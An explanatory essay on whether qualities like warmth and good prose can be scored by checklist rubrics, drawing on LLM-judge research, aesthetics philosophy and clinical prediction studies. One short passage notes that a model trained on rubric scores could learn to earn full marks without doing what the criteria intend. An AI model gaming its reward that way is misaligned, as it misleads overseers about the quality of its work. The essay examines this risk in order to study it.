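# Whether tone, empathy and writing quality can be scored as a checklist

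## What it means to score a quality by checklist

In checklist scoring, a grader answers separate questions about a piece of work and adds up the answers. Teachers mark essays this way, clinical examiners use it to score how doctors talk to patients, and software developers now apply it to the text that large language models (LLMs) produce. The method causes little dispute when the work divides easily into parts that are right or wrong, as an answer in a chemistry exam often does. Tone, empathy and good prose are harder to score this way because people tend to judge them as wholes, and it is an open question whether a sum of separate answers captures what they are judging.

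Much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a difficult letter or a short story, has no answer key, so a program cannot check the reply as it could check a calculation. Developers instead write criteria and have a second model mark the reply against them. For HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. The resulting score can rank responses or models, or it can serve as a reward, the number that a model learns to increase in reinforcement learning. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) lists both uses, and *Writer-R1* (2026) applies the second to open-ended writing. If the score does not match the quality, ranking by it gives the wrong order, and training on it changes how the model writes.

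### The terms

In holistic rating, the grader makes one overall judgement of a piece of work without scoring its parts separately. For example, a reader might give a letter 4 out of 5 for warmth. In analytic scoring, the grader scores several named dimensions and then combines them, as when an examiner gives an essay 4 for organisation and 3 for word choice, for a total of 7.

A checklist item, or criterion, is a statement about the work, such as "the letter mentions the death", that the grader marks as met or not met, or scores on a short scale. An atomic criterion tests only one thing. "The letter is brief and kind" is not atomic, because a letter can be brief without being kind. A rubric is a set of criteria, usually with weights. For example, three statements about a letter, worth three, two and one points, make a small rubric. Education researchers often reserve "rubric" for a list of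 criteria with a written description of each level of performance, and call a yes-or-no list a checklist. Writers on AI use "rubric" for both.

Graders may also compare the work with a reference response or an exemplar. A reference response is a model answer. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, the grader compares each answer with the professor's solution. An exemplar is a sample response with an agreed score, which fixes what that score means. For example, essay markers might read a script that the chief examiner has scored 4 before they start marking.

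An LLM judge is a large language model that grades, for instance by reading a chatbot's reply and reporting whether it advises the patient to seek urgent care. Marked examples can help such judges too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading. They had a model mark students' chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7% when it was shown five marked examples beforehand. They treat the gain as descriptive only.

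Comparative judgement uses no scale. The grader picks the better of two pieces of work, and a statistical procedure turns many such choices into a ranking. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put an absolute value on one. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers chose between pairs of memos and other legal documents on some tasks and scored documents against a rubric on others.

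### The formula and its two assumptions

The standard way to turn a marked checklist into a score is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × met) / sum of positive weights

"Met" is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 if it does not. Some items have negative weights to penalize faults such as an invented fact. For example, if a rubric has items worth 3, 2 and 1 and a penalty of −2, a response that meets the first and third items and incurs the penalty scores (3 + 1 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. The denominator leaves out the penalties, so a faultless response scores 1. Rao and Callison-Burch raise any negative score to 0.

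The first assumption is that each item counts the same regardless of the others. In the rubric above, meeting the two-point item adds a third of the maximum score whether the response is superb or dreadful. A response can therefore make up on one item what it lost on another, which is the defining feature of additive aggregation. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, object that real grading logic has prerequisites, alternatives and overrides that a flat sum cannot express. In their example, once a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, recommending amoxicillin without a warning should count against the reply, and suggesting alternatives to penicillin should earn credit. One remedy is conjunctive aggregation, in which a group of criteria earns credit only if the response meets all of them.

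A score by points can differ widely from an expert's verdict. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a Polish study in which an LLM judge had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three machine-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for cardinal errors. The study did not test whether a rule that fails an answer for one such error would have closed the gap, and the LLM may have overlooked the errors.

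The second assumption is that nothing outside the list matters. Developers sometimes write this into the grader's instructions. The prompt for the LLM judge in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) includes the line "Do not penalize for weaknesses outside the scope of this criterion." A rule like that is useful because graders are prone to the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the scores for separate items. Rao and Callison-Burch put each criterion to the judge in a separate request partly to reduce this effect. But a judge who notices a problem that no item covers has nowhere to record it.

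### Two condolence messages

Suppose a rubric for condolence messages gives one point each for naming the loss, expressing sympathy, using the bereaved person's name, offering help, giving no advice and staying under 80 words. Ruth's father has died, and she receives these two messages.

> Dear Ruth, I was so sorry to hear that your father died. I keep thinking of him in the garden, handing tomatoes over the fence to anyone who slowed down. I'll be home all week, and I can collect the children on any day you like, or just come and sit with you. With love, Dan

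> Dear Ruth, We have received notice of the death of your father. Please accept our sympathy. Should you require assistance, you may contact the office during working hours. Regards, Daniel Marsh

Both messages meet all six items, so both score 6/6, or 1.00, though most readers would call Dan's warm and the office's cold. Dan shares a memory of the father that only someone who knew him could have, and Ruth can accept his offer with a single word. The office's offer is worded like a service notice and leaves her to ask for help during working hours. The rubric misses these differences because it checks whether the parts of a condolence message are present, while the warmth of Dan's message lies mostly in how he wrote them.

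The obvious repair is to add a seventh item, "recalls something particular about the person who died". Dan's message then scores 7/7 and the office's 6/7, or 0.86, which puts them in the right order. But a colleague who never met the father could write Ruth a lovely note and also get 6/7, because they have no memory to share. The office could regain full marks by adding that its records show him at the 2019 summer reception, which would not make its message any warmer.

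Changing the weights will not help here. The colleague's note and the original office notice have identical answers on all seven items, so any rule that uses only those answers, additive or conjunctive, must give them identical scores. The items leave out the information needed to tell the two apart. In the penicillin example, the items might hold all the needed information, with some of it lost when they are summed, and a better formula can fix that.

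The seventh item could instead be "the message sounds warm". This would probably sort all of these messages correctly, but only because it is a holistic rating of warmth placed on the list, and the other six items would contribute nothing to the distinction. Advice on writing rubrics tends to rule out such items. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns against vague words such as "good" and "nice" in its instructions for generating rubrics, and *Rubricon* (2026) advises leaving out subjective criteria that a simple grading model cannot mark reliably. This advice is sensible because graders may read vague items differently, but it also removes the one item that would have captured the difference between Dan and the office.

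Such ties occur in real grading. Yang and colleagues prompted an LLM to write legal documents at three levels of quality, and lawyers scored the documents on criteria that legal experts had written. When the researchers compared documents from different levels on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The criteria may still be sound, because a better document may be no better on a given point.

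### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The condolence example bears on whether a checklist can define a quality, so that being warm just means meeting the items. One cold message with full marks is enough to refute a particular list as a definition. It does not prove that every list would fail, or show how often cold messages get full marks.

Whether the sum can predict the overall rating is a statistical question, and a list can predict well without defining the quality. In a large batch of ordinary condolence messages, people who take trouble over the tone may also be the people who remember to name the loss and offer help. The six-item score could then follow readers' ratings of warmth quite closely, with Ruth's pair as a rare exception. Conversely, well-chosen items will predict badly if their weights are wrong or the graders are careless.

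Training a model to increase the sum may not improve its writing. Even if higher sums go with better writing in messages people wrote for their own reasons, that link may not hold once a model is trained to raise the score, because the office notice is an easy way to earn full marks. Dhole and colleagues raise this risk about their own scoring programs, which a model could learn to satisfy without doing what the criteria intend. But training on even a crude list might help a model that often fails to mention the death.

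Evidence on one question therefore does not settle the others. A high correlation between checklist sums and ratings does not show whether the checklist defines the quality or what training on it would produce. A philosophical argument that taste has no rules could be true even if a checklist predicted ratings very well. Yang and colleagues, for instance, measured how well two ways of scoring recovered an intended order of quality, but left comparing them as training signals for later work.

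Another problem is that the second question treats the holistic rating as the standard, though holistic graders have their own faults. Nagl cites research in which law answers got higher grades when they were longer and when the handwriting was more legible. Yang and colleagues argue that each method of assessment is itself a definition of quality, so there is no neutral standard for choosing between them. When a checklist total and a holistic rating disagree, either could be wrong.

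### How researchers measure agreement

Pearson's correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter. Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. Nagl points out that r can be 1 even if every grade is three points too high. That error wouldn't affect a ranking, but it could change who passes.

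Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Suppose readers rank five messages A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and a checklist ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's coefficient (ρ) is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks, and here it is 0.8. Kendall's coefficient (τ) counts pairs. Of the ten possible pairs, eight are in the same order in both rankings and two are in the opposite order, so τ is (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6. Because the two coefficients differ even for the same rankings, a reader should not compare a ρ from one study with a τ from another. Ties complicate the calculation, and checklists produce many of them, because six equally weighted items allow only seven possible scores. *LexRubric* (2026), a set of legal tasks with expert criteria, uses a version of τ called τ-b, which adjusts the denominator for pairs that tie in one ranking.

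For yes-or-no verdicts the simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two graders agree, and it can mislead. If 90% of messages stay under 80 words, two graders who each say "yes" nine times in ten at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two LLM judges on criteria for research reports and found that they agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a κ of 0.53. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 54%. On scales with several steps, researchers often use a weighted κ, which counts small disagreements less heavily than large ones.

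The usual yardstick for all these figures is how well human graders agree among themselves. One measure of that agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the pieces of work and not from differences between graders or from error. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The ICC was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the mean of all 17, so matching a panel's average with a checklist score is quite different from matching a single reader's grade.

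Pairwise win rate is the share of comparisons in which a method prefers the response that ought to win, and guessing would achieve 50%. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the lawyers' direct choices favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for their rubric scores. The gap looks far larger in rank correlation, where the same data give a mean ρ of 0.908 for direct choices and 0.150 for rubrics. This is because the researchers pooled about 17 judgements for each comparison before computing ρ, and pooling can turn a modest but consistent preference into a nearly perfect order. The better documents were also longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate, on a simplifying assumption, that length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing.

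The result also depends on how ties are counted. Yang and colleagues count a tie as half a win. Dhole and colleagues use a similar measure, preference accuracy, but give credit only when the preferred response scores higher. The two messages to Ruth tie on the six-item rubric, so the pair would get 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

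## Philosophers on whether taste follows rules

Philosophers were already arguing in the eighteenth century about whether rules can settle questions of taste. Early in the century a group of French literary theorists, *les géomètres*, wanted to bring to criticism the rigour that Descartes had brought to physics. Jean-Baptiste Dubos disagreed, writing in 1719 that people find out whether a stew is good by tasting it, not by defining the qualities of each ingredient and examining the proportions. Kant wrote in 1790 that if a poem failed to please him, he would stop his ears against any critic who cited rules to prove it beautiful. Both remarks are in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), along with a qualification by Hume, who thought that a reader may need a good deal of reasoning to grasp a poem properly, but that the judgement that follows is still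 a matter of feeling.

### Sibley's argument

The modern debate starts from Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). Sibley observes that anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a novel has many characters or that a painting is mostly blue and green. It takes something more to tell that a poem is tightly knit or that a picture lacks balance. Sibley calls this extra ability taste, by which he means a capacity to notice things, not personal liking. He calls words that need taste to apply aesthetic terms, and his examples include "graceful", "delicate", "moving", "trite" and "sentimental". People use such words about faces, furniture and gardens as well as art.

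On his account, aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary ones. A picture may be delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines, and it is always fair to ask what makes it delicate, even if nobody can immediately say. But he denies that any set of ordinary features guarantees an aesthetic quality.

Sibley argues that aesthetic terms lack both strict definitions and the looser conditions that govern other words. "Square" is strictly defined as a shape with four equal sides and four right angles. "Lazy" and "intelligent" have no such definition, but they still have conditions. Being good at chess can only count towards intelligence, and once a person has enough such abilities, nobody who accepts the facts can deny that he is intelligent. "Contract" is looser in another way, because offer and acceptance are enough to make one unless something such as fraud or duress cancels it.

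His main example is a vase you have not seen, which someone describes as pale pink, somewhat curving and lightly mottled. You don't have to conclude that it is delicate, even if you then hear that it is also tall and thin, because the whole description would also fit a vase that is merely insipid. It would be odd to call something delicate because of its bright, intense colouring, since delicacy typically goes with pale colour, slimness and lightness. But those features go just as typically with being insipid, wan or washed out. Adding more of them therefore never forces you to agree that the vase is delicate, whereas if you keep hearing that a man leaves his work unfinished, at some point you must agree that he is lazy.

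Some features don't consistently count for or against a quality. Regular metre and rhyme give one poem its strength and make another monotonous, and a pale patch that helps make one picture delicate may spoil another. Sibley argues that more words, or even exact samples of every shade and curve, would not solve this, because the quality depends on one particular combination, and a slight change might make all the difference.

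Sibley allows one exception, that conditions can rule out an aesthetic term even though they cannot establish that it applies. A painting that consists solely of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground cannot be garish, given what the word means. In *Aesthetic Appraisal*, Simpson (1975) thinks it clearer to call brightness or vividness a necessary condition of garishness. On either account, a checklist item that looks for a disqualifying fault has a better claim to be part of a quality's definition than one that looks for a typical merit. The fault must be sweeping, however, since Sibley points out that a painting can be garish even though much of its colour is pale.

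### Dependence without a rule

It may seem contradictory to say that delicacy depends on shape and colour and that no rule leads from shape and colour to delicacy. The philosopher Eddy Zemach made this objection. The answer is that the dependence is very weak. It requires only that two things alike in every non-aesthetic respect cannot differ aesthetically, a relation that philosophers call supervenience. If N(x) stands for all the non-aesthetic features of an object x, and A(x) for its aesthetic qualities, then:

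if N(x) = N(y), then A(x) = A(y)

Supervenience does imply a kind of rule, that anything exactly like this vase is just as delicate. But the rule covers only this vase and its perfect copies, so it doesn't help with the next vase. A checklist records a handful of features, C(x), and two objects can have the same C but differ in N. Dan's message and the office notice are such a pair on the six-item list. An entry in the International Lexicon of Aesthetics also points out that supervenience leaves open which non-aesthetic features matter.

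Zemach also argued that some non-aesthetic descriptions do settle which aesthetic qualities a work has, such as a musical score or a grid of numbers giving the colour at every point of a painting. Kulka agrees in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* and adds an example from poetry. A list stating that the first word of Blake's "The Lily" is "The", the second "modest", the third "Rose" and so on to the end is a non-aesthetic description, yet it contains the whole poem. Kulka concludes that Sibley went too far in writing that things may be described "as fully as we please" without our having to admit that they are graceful, and he restricts the claim to partial descriptions. The restricted claim still applies to a checklist, which describes a letter only partially, but a reader with the whole letter has the equivalent of the complete list of Blake's words.

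Kulka argues that even a nearly complete description fails. Changing the line between the Mona Lisa's lips removes the air of mystery, although more than 99% of the number grid describing the painting stays the same. This shows that the share of matching canvas is a bad measure of how similar two paintings are in quality. It doesn't show that every partial description is useless, because one that left out the background but kept the mouth would preserve much more of what people admire than one that got only the mouth wrong.

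### Wholes and sums

An argument in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) bears on whether a checklist's scores can simply be added up. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. In his example, a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or no value, and merely being conscious of something may also have very little. Yet being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, far more than the sum of the two.

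Moore was writing about ethics, but his principle also applies to letters. An apology and an explanation of what went wrong are each worth something to a customer, but together they may read as an excuse and be worth less than the apology alone. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it counts each item regardless of the others.

Moore's principle counts against adding up item scores, but not against every rule for combining them. Six yes-or-no items have 2⁶, or 64, possible patterns of answers, and a table that gives each pattern its own value would allow for every way the items might affect one another. Sibley's argument counts against the table too, because two vases can match on every item and still differ in delicacy. Moore also thought that a part keeps its own value in whatever whole it appears, whereas Sibley thought the same pale patch can help one picture and harm another.

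### Canons and critics' reasons

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that criticism has general standards. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics*, he defended three "General Canons" (unity, complexity and intensity) through a long historical analysis of the reasons critics had given. He also allowed for narrower merits such as humour. Each counts in a work's favour, but other qualities may outweigh it. This looks much like a rubric with three main criteria.

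Beardsley's canons connect qualities such as unity with the verdict that a work is good, while Sibley's argument concerns the earlier step from plain features to those qualities. Sibley separates the two steps and lists "unified" among his aesthetic terms. If both men are right, as they could be, a marker could use the canons to reach an overall verdict on a story but would need taste to decide whether the story is unified. A rubric on this model would consist of a few holistic ratings of separate qualities and a way to combine them. Combining them is not simple, because a writer can make a plot less unified by making it more complex.

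If taste follows no rules, it is puzzling that critics give reasons at all. Arnold Isenberg argued in "Critical Communication" (1949) that a critic's reasons direct the reader's attention. One of his examples is a critic who points to a wavelike outline running through a group of figures in El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. The remark works because the reader can look at the picture and see what the critic saw, though nobody supposes that wavelike outlines make paintings better in general. Sibley similarly describes critics pointing out a line or a patch of colour, offering comparisons, repeating themselves and even waving their arms.

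On this view, "look at the tomatoes over the fence" is a good reason for calling Dan's note warm when said to somebody who has the note in front of them. The remark failed as a checklist item for marking other notes, because the office could meet it from its records. A good comment on one piece of work may therefore be a poor criterion for judging others.

A weakness of Isenberg's account is that repetition and gesture might persuade people to see a quality that is not there, so persuading them does not prove the critic right. Simpson quotes a later paper in which Sibley ties correct use to the group of people who regularly agree on the finest discriminations. Simpson objects that even complete agreement would not prove a judgement valid, and looks for the missing support in the knowledge and experience a society has accumulated. For example, showing that a device is commonplace can defeat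 the claim that it is noteworthy. Agreement on holistic ratings does not prove them valid either, since practised readers can share a mistake.

### Whether aesthetic terms are a separate kind

Sibley's thesis depends on a distinction between aesthetic and other terms. Eaton (1998) notes in *Aesthetic concepts* that many philosophers accept that there are no aesthetic laws such as "all roses are beautiful", while others deny that aesthetic concepts differ in kind from the rest. Ted Cohen attacked the distinction in "Aesthetic/Non-aesthetic and the Concept of Taste" (1973). He argued that, for almost any word on Sibley's list, a person with ordinary eyesight and intelligence can sometimes apply it correctly, so the need for taste cannot be what distinguishes aesthetic terms. Zemach added that Sibley's account is circular, since it explains aesthetic terms by taste and taste by the ability to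 use aesthetic terms.

Sibley anticipated part of this. He grants that people can sometimes call a glass delicate simply because it is thin, and that in a border area bright colours lead straight to "gay" and reds and yellows to "warm". Kulka accepts that there is a circle but thinks it matters little, since Sibley never set out to define aesthetic terms and most people know roughly which words he means. The objection is a bigger problem for any sharp division between objective checklist items and subjective overall judgements. Judging "uses the bereaved person's name" takes no taste and judging "sounds warm" plainly takes some, but "makes an offer that is easy to accept" falls somewhere in between, and a rubric writer may well want items of that kind.

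Peter Kivy argued in *Speaking of Art* (1973) that at least some of Sibley's terms do have conditions. Kulka gives examples that support him. Someone who has never seen Notre-Dame can conclude that it is Gothic from a description of its height, pointed arches, ribbed vaults and flying buttresses. A plain account of the plot and scenes of the 1935 film *Anna Karenina* is enough to show that it is tragic and dramatic, and both words could count as aesthetic terms in Sibley's sense. Kulka also thinks that rules govern negative judgements such as "boring" and "ugly", which leaves Sibley's thesis covering only terms of praise, such as "graceful" and "well balanced".

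A defender could reply that "tragic" was never an aesthetic term, because applying it takes no taste. But if every word that turns out to have conditions is removed from the list of aesthetic terms, the thesis becomes true by definition and we learn nothing from it about grace or warmth. Kulka's narrower version avoids this problem because it lists in advance the words it covers.

### The same words in another setting

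Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) argues that the aesthetic qualities a work seems to have depend on the category in which people see it. Walton imagines a society whose artists make "guernicas", which have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but surfaces that stick out from the wall like relief maps. To people used to seeing *Guernica* as a painting, it looks violent and dynamic. To people who see it as a guernica, it is unusually flat and might look cold, lifeless or serene. Walton still considers "violent" the correct description, because Picasso meant to make a painting and his society had an established practice of painting.

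Walton's argument enlarges the set of facts on which the quality depends to include the maker's intention and the customs of the time, but it does not bring back rules of the kind that Sibley denied. Two objects that look alike can then differ aesthetically without breaking the supervenience principle, as long as N includes their history. The same holds for messages. If the office had copied out Dan's words about the tomatoes and sent them to Ruth under its own letterhead, she would hardly have found them warm. A grader who sees only the text cannot tell the two cases apart, whether by using a checklist or by giving one overall rating.

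### "Warm", "sincere" and "condescending"

Sibley's own terms include "trite", "sentimental" and "moving", so his argument applies directly to writing quality. Prose has few sensory qualities, but it may not need them to have aesthetic properties. In *Against Aesthetic/Sensory Dependence*, Benovsky (2016) argues that theories and mathematical proofs have real aesthetic properties that don't depend on anything sensory. Tone is a harder case, because "warm", "sincere" and "condescending" describe how people treat one another. Sibley does not discuss these words in that sense, so what follows extends his argument to them.

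Philosophers disagree about whether words close to "tone" and "empathy", such as "courteous", have conditions for their use. Sibley lists "discourteous" with "lazy" and "intelligent" among the words that do. Simpson holds that qualities of character, including courtesy and courage, are no more governed by conditions than grace is. He argues that courage requires steadfastness in the face of apparent danger, but that steadfastness is not enough. Calling conduct courageous also marks it as out of the ordinary, and what is ordinary varies between societies. A hunting people may expect its men to endure greater dangers than a trading people does. Sibley could reply that these expectations are further conditions, but that reply works only as far as someone can state them.

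"Condescending" seems to behave much as Sibley thought "discourteous" does. Suppose a cardiologist gives her profession and asks a technical question, and the answer begins by explaining what a pulse is and ends by congratulating her on keeping up. It is hard to accept those facts and deny that the answer is condescending. The same explanation would be proper for a child, but a checklist item can allow for that by specifying "explains something the reader has shown she already knows." The list would never be complete, since a single "as I'm sure you can appreciate" may be enough by itself, but Sibley accepts open lists for words of this type.

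"Warm" looks more like "delicate". First names, expressions of feeling and offers of help are typical of warm messages, but equally of gushing or ingratiating ones, much as pale colour and slimness go with both delicacy and insipidity. Two lines between old friends can be warm without any of these features. Warmth also has negative conditions, since a message containing only a reference number and a deadline cannot be warm. *Personal Qualities and the Intentional Fallacy* (1972) quotes Beardsley's view that critics borrow words such as "decorous", "calm" and "controlled" from the moral side of human nature and apply them to art as metaphors. "Warm" as a description of prose may have a similar origin.

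"Sincere" is different again, because it depends on the writer's state of mind. Simpson notes that a vase is graceful if it typically appears graceful, whereas a man can act courageous without having any courage. Sincerity is like courage. Two friends could send identical notes, one in grief and the other out of politeness, and only the first would be sincere. Neither a checklist about the text nor an overall reading of it can define sincerity. Graders can judge only whether a message sounds sincere.

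In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) writes as the head of a philosophy department who had to produce and read a great deal of praise. He observes that even sincere praise can be hollow if it is general and formulaic, containing only the sorts of things that admirers generally say. This is awkward for checklists of tone, because an item such as "praises the reader's effort" has to be general enough to fit many messages, and a writer can meet it with the kind of stock phrase that Johnston finds hollow.

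### Defining a quality and guessing it

Sibley imagines a man who has no taste and wants to hide it. By careful observation, the man works out rules for which objects people call delicate, and with some intelligent guessing he "might frequently say the right things". Sibley objects that the man has guessed that an object is delicate without seeing that it is. Someone could falsely tell him that a thing was delicate, and explain why, and he would not detect the deception.

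Zemach thought that such a man could do as well as a colour-blind physicist who identifies red objects by measuring wavelengths. Kulka replied that laws connect colours to wavelengths, but that no such laws exist for balance. He compared a crowded Venetian scene by Gentile Bellini with a portrait by Jawlensky and a still life by Braque. All three are well balanced, and he could find nothing else they had in common. This is a good reason to doubt that there are laws of balance, but a tendency would be enough for the guesser.

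Kulka takes Sibley to be making the stronger claim that knowing some of a work's plain features might not even raise the probability of judging it correctly. Sibley's remark that the man might as easily have been wrong as right gives this reading some support. But Sibley also allows that the man can reasonably think an object "very possibly delicate", and that slimness and pale colour count typically towards delicacy. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such features carry no information at all. Zemach argues from everyday experience that people who hear a film's plot from a friend form a fair idea of what the film will be like. Kulka grants this for "tragic" and "dramatic".

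How good the guesses are for words such as "graceful" or "warm" is a question for statistics, and Sibley's argument leaves it open.

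## How well weighted sums reproduce expert judgement

The best general argument for scoring by parts comes from studies that psychologists have run since the 1920s. In these studies, an expert and a simple formula both predict something about a person, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and the researchers compare their accuracy. The formula is similar to Sibley's man without taste, who uses rules about visible features to guess which things are delicate.

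### Formulas against experts

One of the earliest formulas was a plain checklist. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, favoured each one's success. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that the checklist's predictions of success were right 76% of the time and its predictions of failure 69%. Two prison psychiatrists did slightly better on success, at 85% and 80%, but much worse on failure, at 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also leave doubtful cases undecided, while the checklist produced a prediction for every parolee.

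Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) collected between 16 and 20 comparisons of predictions made by experts and by formulas. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) reclassified the exception as a tie. In one of the studies, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted students' first-term grades using an interview, several test scores and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only school rank and an aptitude score correlated 0.45 with the men's grades, against 0.35 for the counsellors. For the women, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.69.

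Grove and Meehl also report that, of 136 studies, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert was in 8, and the two were close in the other 64. The experts usually had all the information the formula used, and more. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) report in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. That is a modest lead, but a formula that only matches an expert is still cheaper. However, the studies concern health and human behaviour, and none of the outcomes Grove and Meehl list is a judgement of style or tone.

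### A model of the judge

A formula can also imitate an expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The clinicians saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of these scores that best matched the clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

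Goldberg then compared the clinicians and their models with the diagnoses. The model was more accurate than the clinician it imitated for 25 of the 29 clinicians (86%). The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the clinicians. When Goldberg built the models on half the patients and tested them on the other half, 86% of the models were still more accurate than their clinicians.

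It seems odd that a copy could beat the original. Goldberg explains it with an equation:

clinician's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Here Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnosis and the best possible weighted sum of the scores, and Rₛ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the weighted sum that imitates them. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between the part of the diagnosis that the first sum leaves unexplained and the part of the ratings that the second leaves unexplained. It is positive if the clinician noticed something valid that no weighted sum of the scores could express.

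The average values were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08, so the first term of the clinician's accuracy is about 0.24 and the second about 0.05. The model loses the second term, but it applies its weights consistently, which raises the first term to 0.31. So the clinicians saw a little that the weighted sums did not capture, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than this raised it.

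An Rₛ of 0.77 means that a weighted sum accounted for about 59% of the variation in a typical clinician's ratings. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, a weighted sum correlated 0.89 with the average, accounting for about 79% of its variation. But the model no longer predicted the diagnosis better than the ratings did. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis and the model 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the clinicians' inconsistency. A checklist that improves on a single marker may therefore add nothing to a large panel.

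### Experts who rate the parts

Goldberg's clinicians worked from ready-made scores, whereas Hillel Einhorn (1972) had experts supply the scores as well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes his study, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a number of features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The overall ratings had correlations of almost zero with survival, and some ran in the wrong direction. The features coded by the same doctors did predict survival when combined in a regression.

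The regression had an advantage because its weights were fitted to the survival times, which the doctors did not know. A study in Meehl's book partly addresses this problem. Skilled readers of case records rated several factors from a client's first interview, and a crude formula combined the ratings to predict the client's later "movement", or progress. The formula's predictions correlated 0.62 with progress in the cases used to build it and 0.52 in 47 new ones. When the same readers predicted progress directly, their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with one another.

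Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining what they find. He compares them to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than lesser experts but know which ones to look at.

The parts need not be objective, either. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items were vague, such as whether a patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", and its author set the weights by judgement. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists identified 52%. By analogy, this gives some support to a rubric based on Beardsley's canons, in which a reader with taste judges qualities such as unity and a formula combines the judgements.

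### Why equal weights do nearly as well

Regression chooses the weights that best fit a set of known outcomes. Dawes calls a weighted sum improper if its weights come from anywhere else, such as intuition, a model of a judge, or a decision to count every item equally. He compared the methods on five datasets, and the table gives each method's correlation with the outcome. The last column shows how the fitted weights did on cases that were not used to fit them.

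| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | not given |

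Equal weights beat the judges in all four comparisons and the fitted weights in three. Fitted weights do badly on small samples because they adapt to chance patterns in the data. Dawes says they need 15 or 20 cases per item before they reliably do better than equal weights. The grades data had 90 students and 10 items, or 9 cases per item. Goldberg's data had 861 patients and 11 scores, or about 78 cases per score, and the fitted weights did clearly better there.

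Equal weights also lose little because different weightings of the same items usually give similar totals. Take two items, X and Y, with the same spread and no correlation between them. One grader scores X + 2Y and another 2X + Y, so they disagree completely about which item matters more, yet their totals correlate at 0.80. In general, if the correlation between the items is r, the correlation between the totals is

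(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

Suppose two checklist items have equal spread and a correlation of r. If one total gives the first item twice the weight of the second, and another total does the reverse, the two totals correlate at 0.93 when r is 0.5 and at 0.50 when r is −0.5. Whether an item gets two points or three therefore matters little when the items tend to go together. It matters more when doing well on one item usually means doing worse on another, as with brevity and thoroughness.

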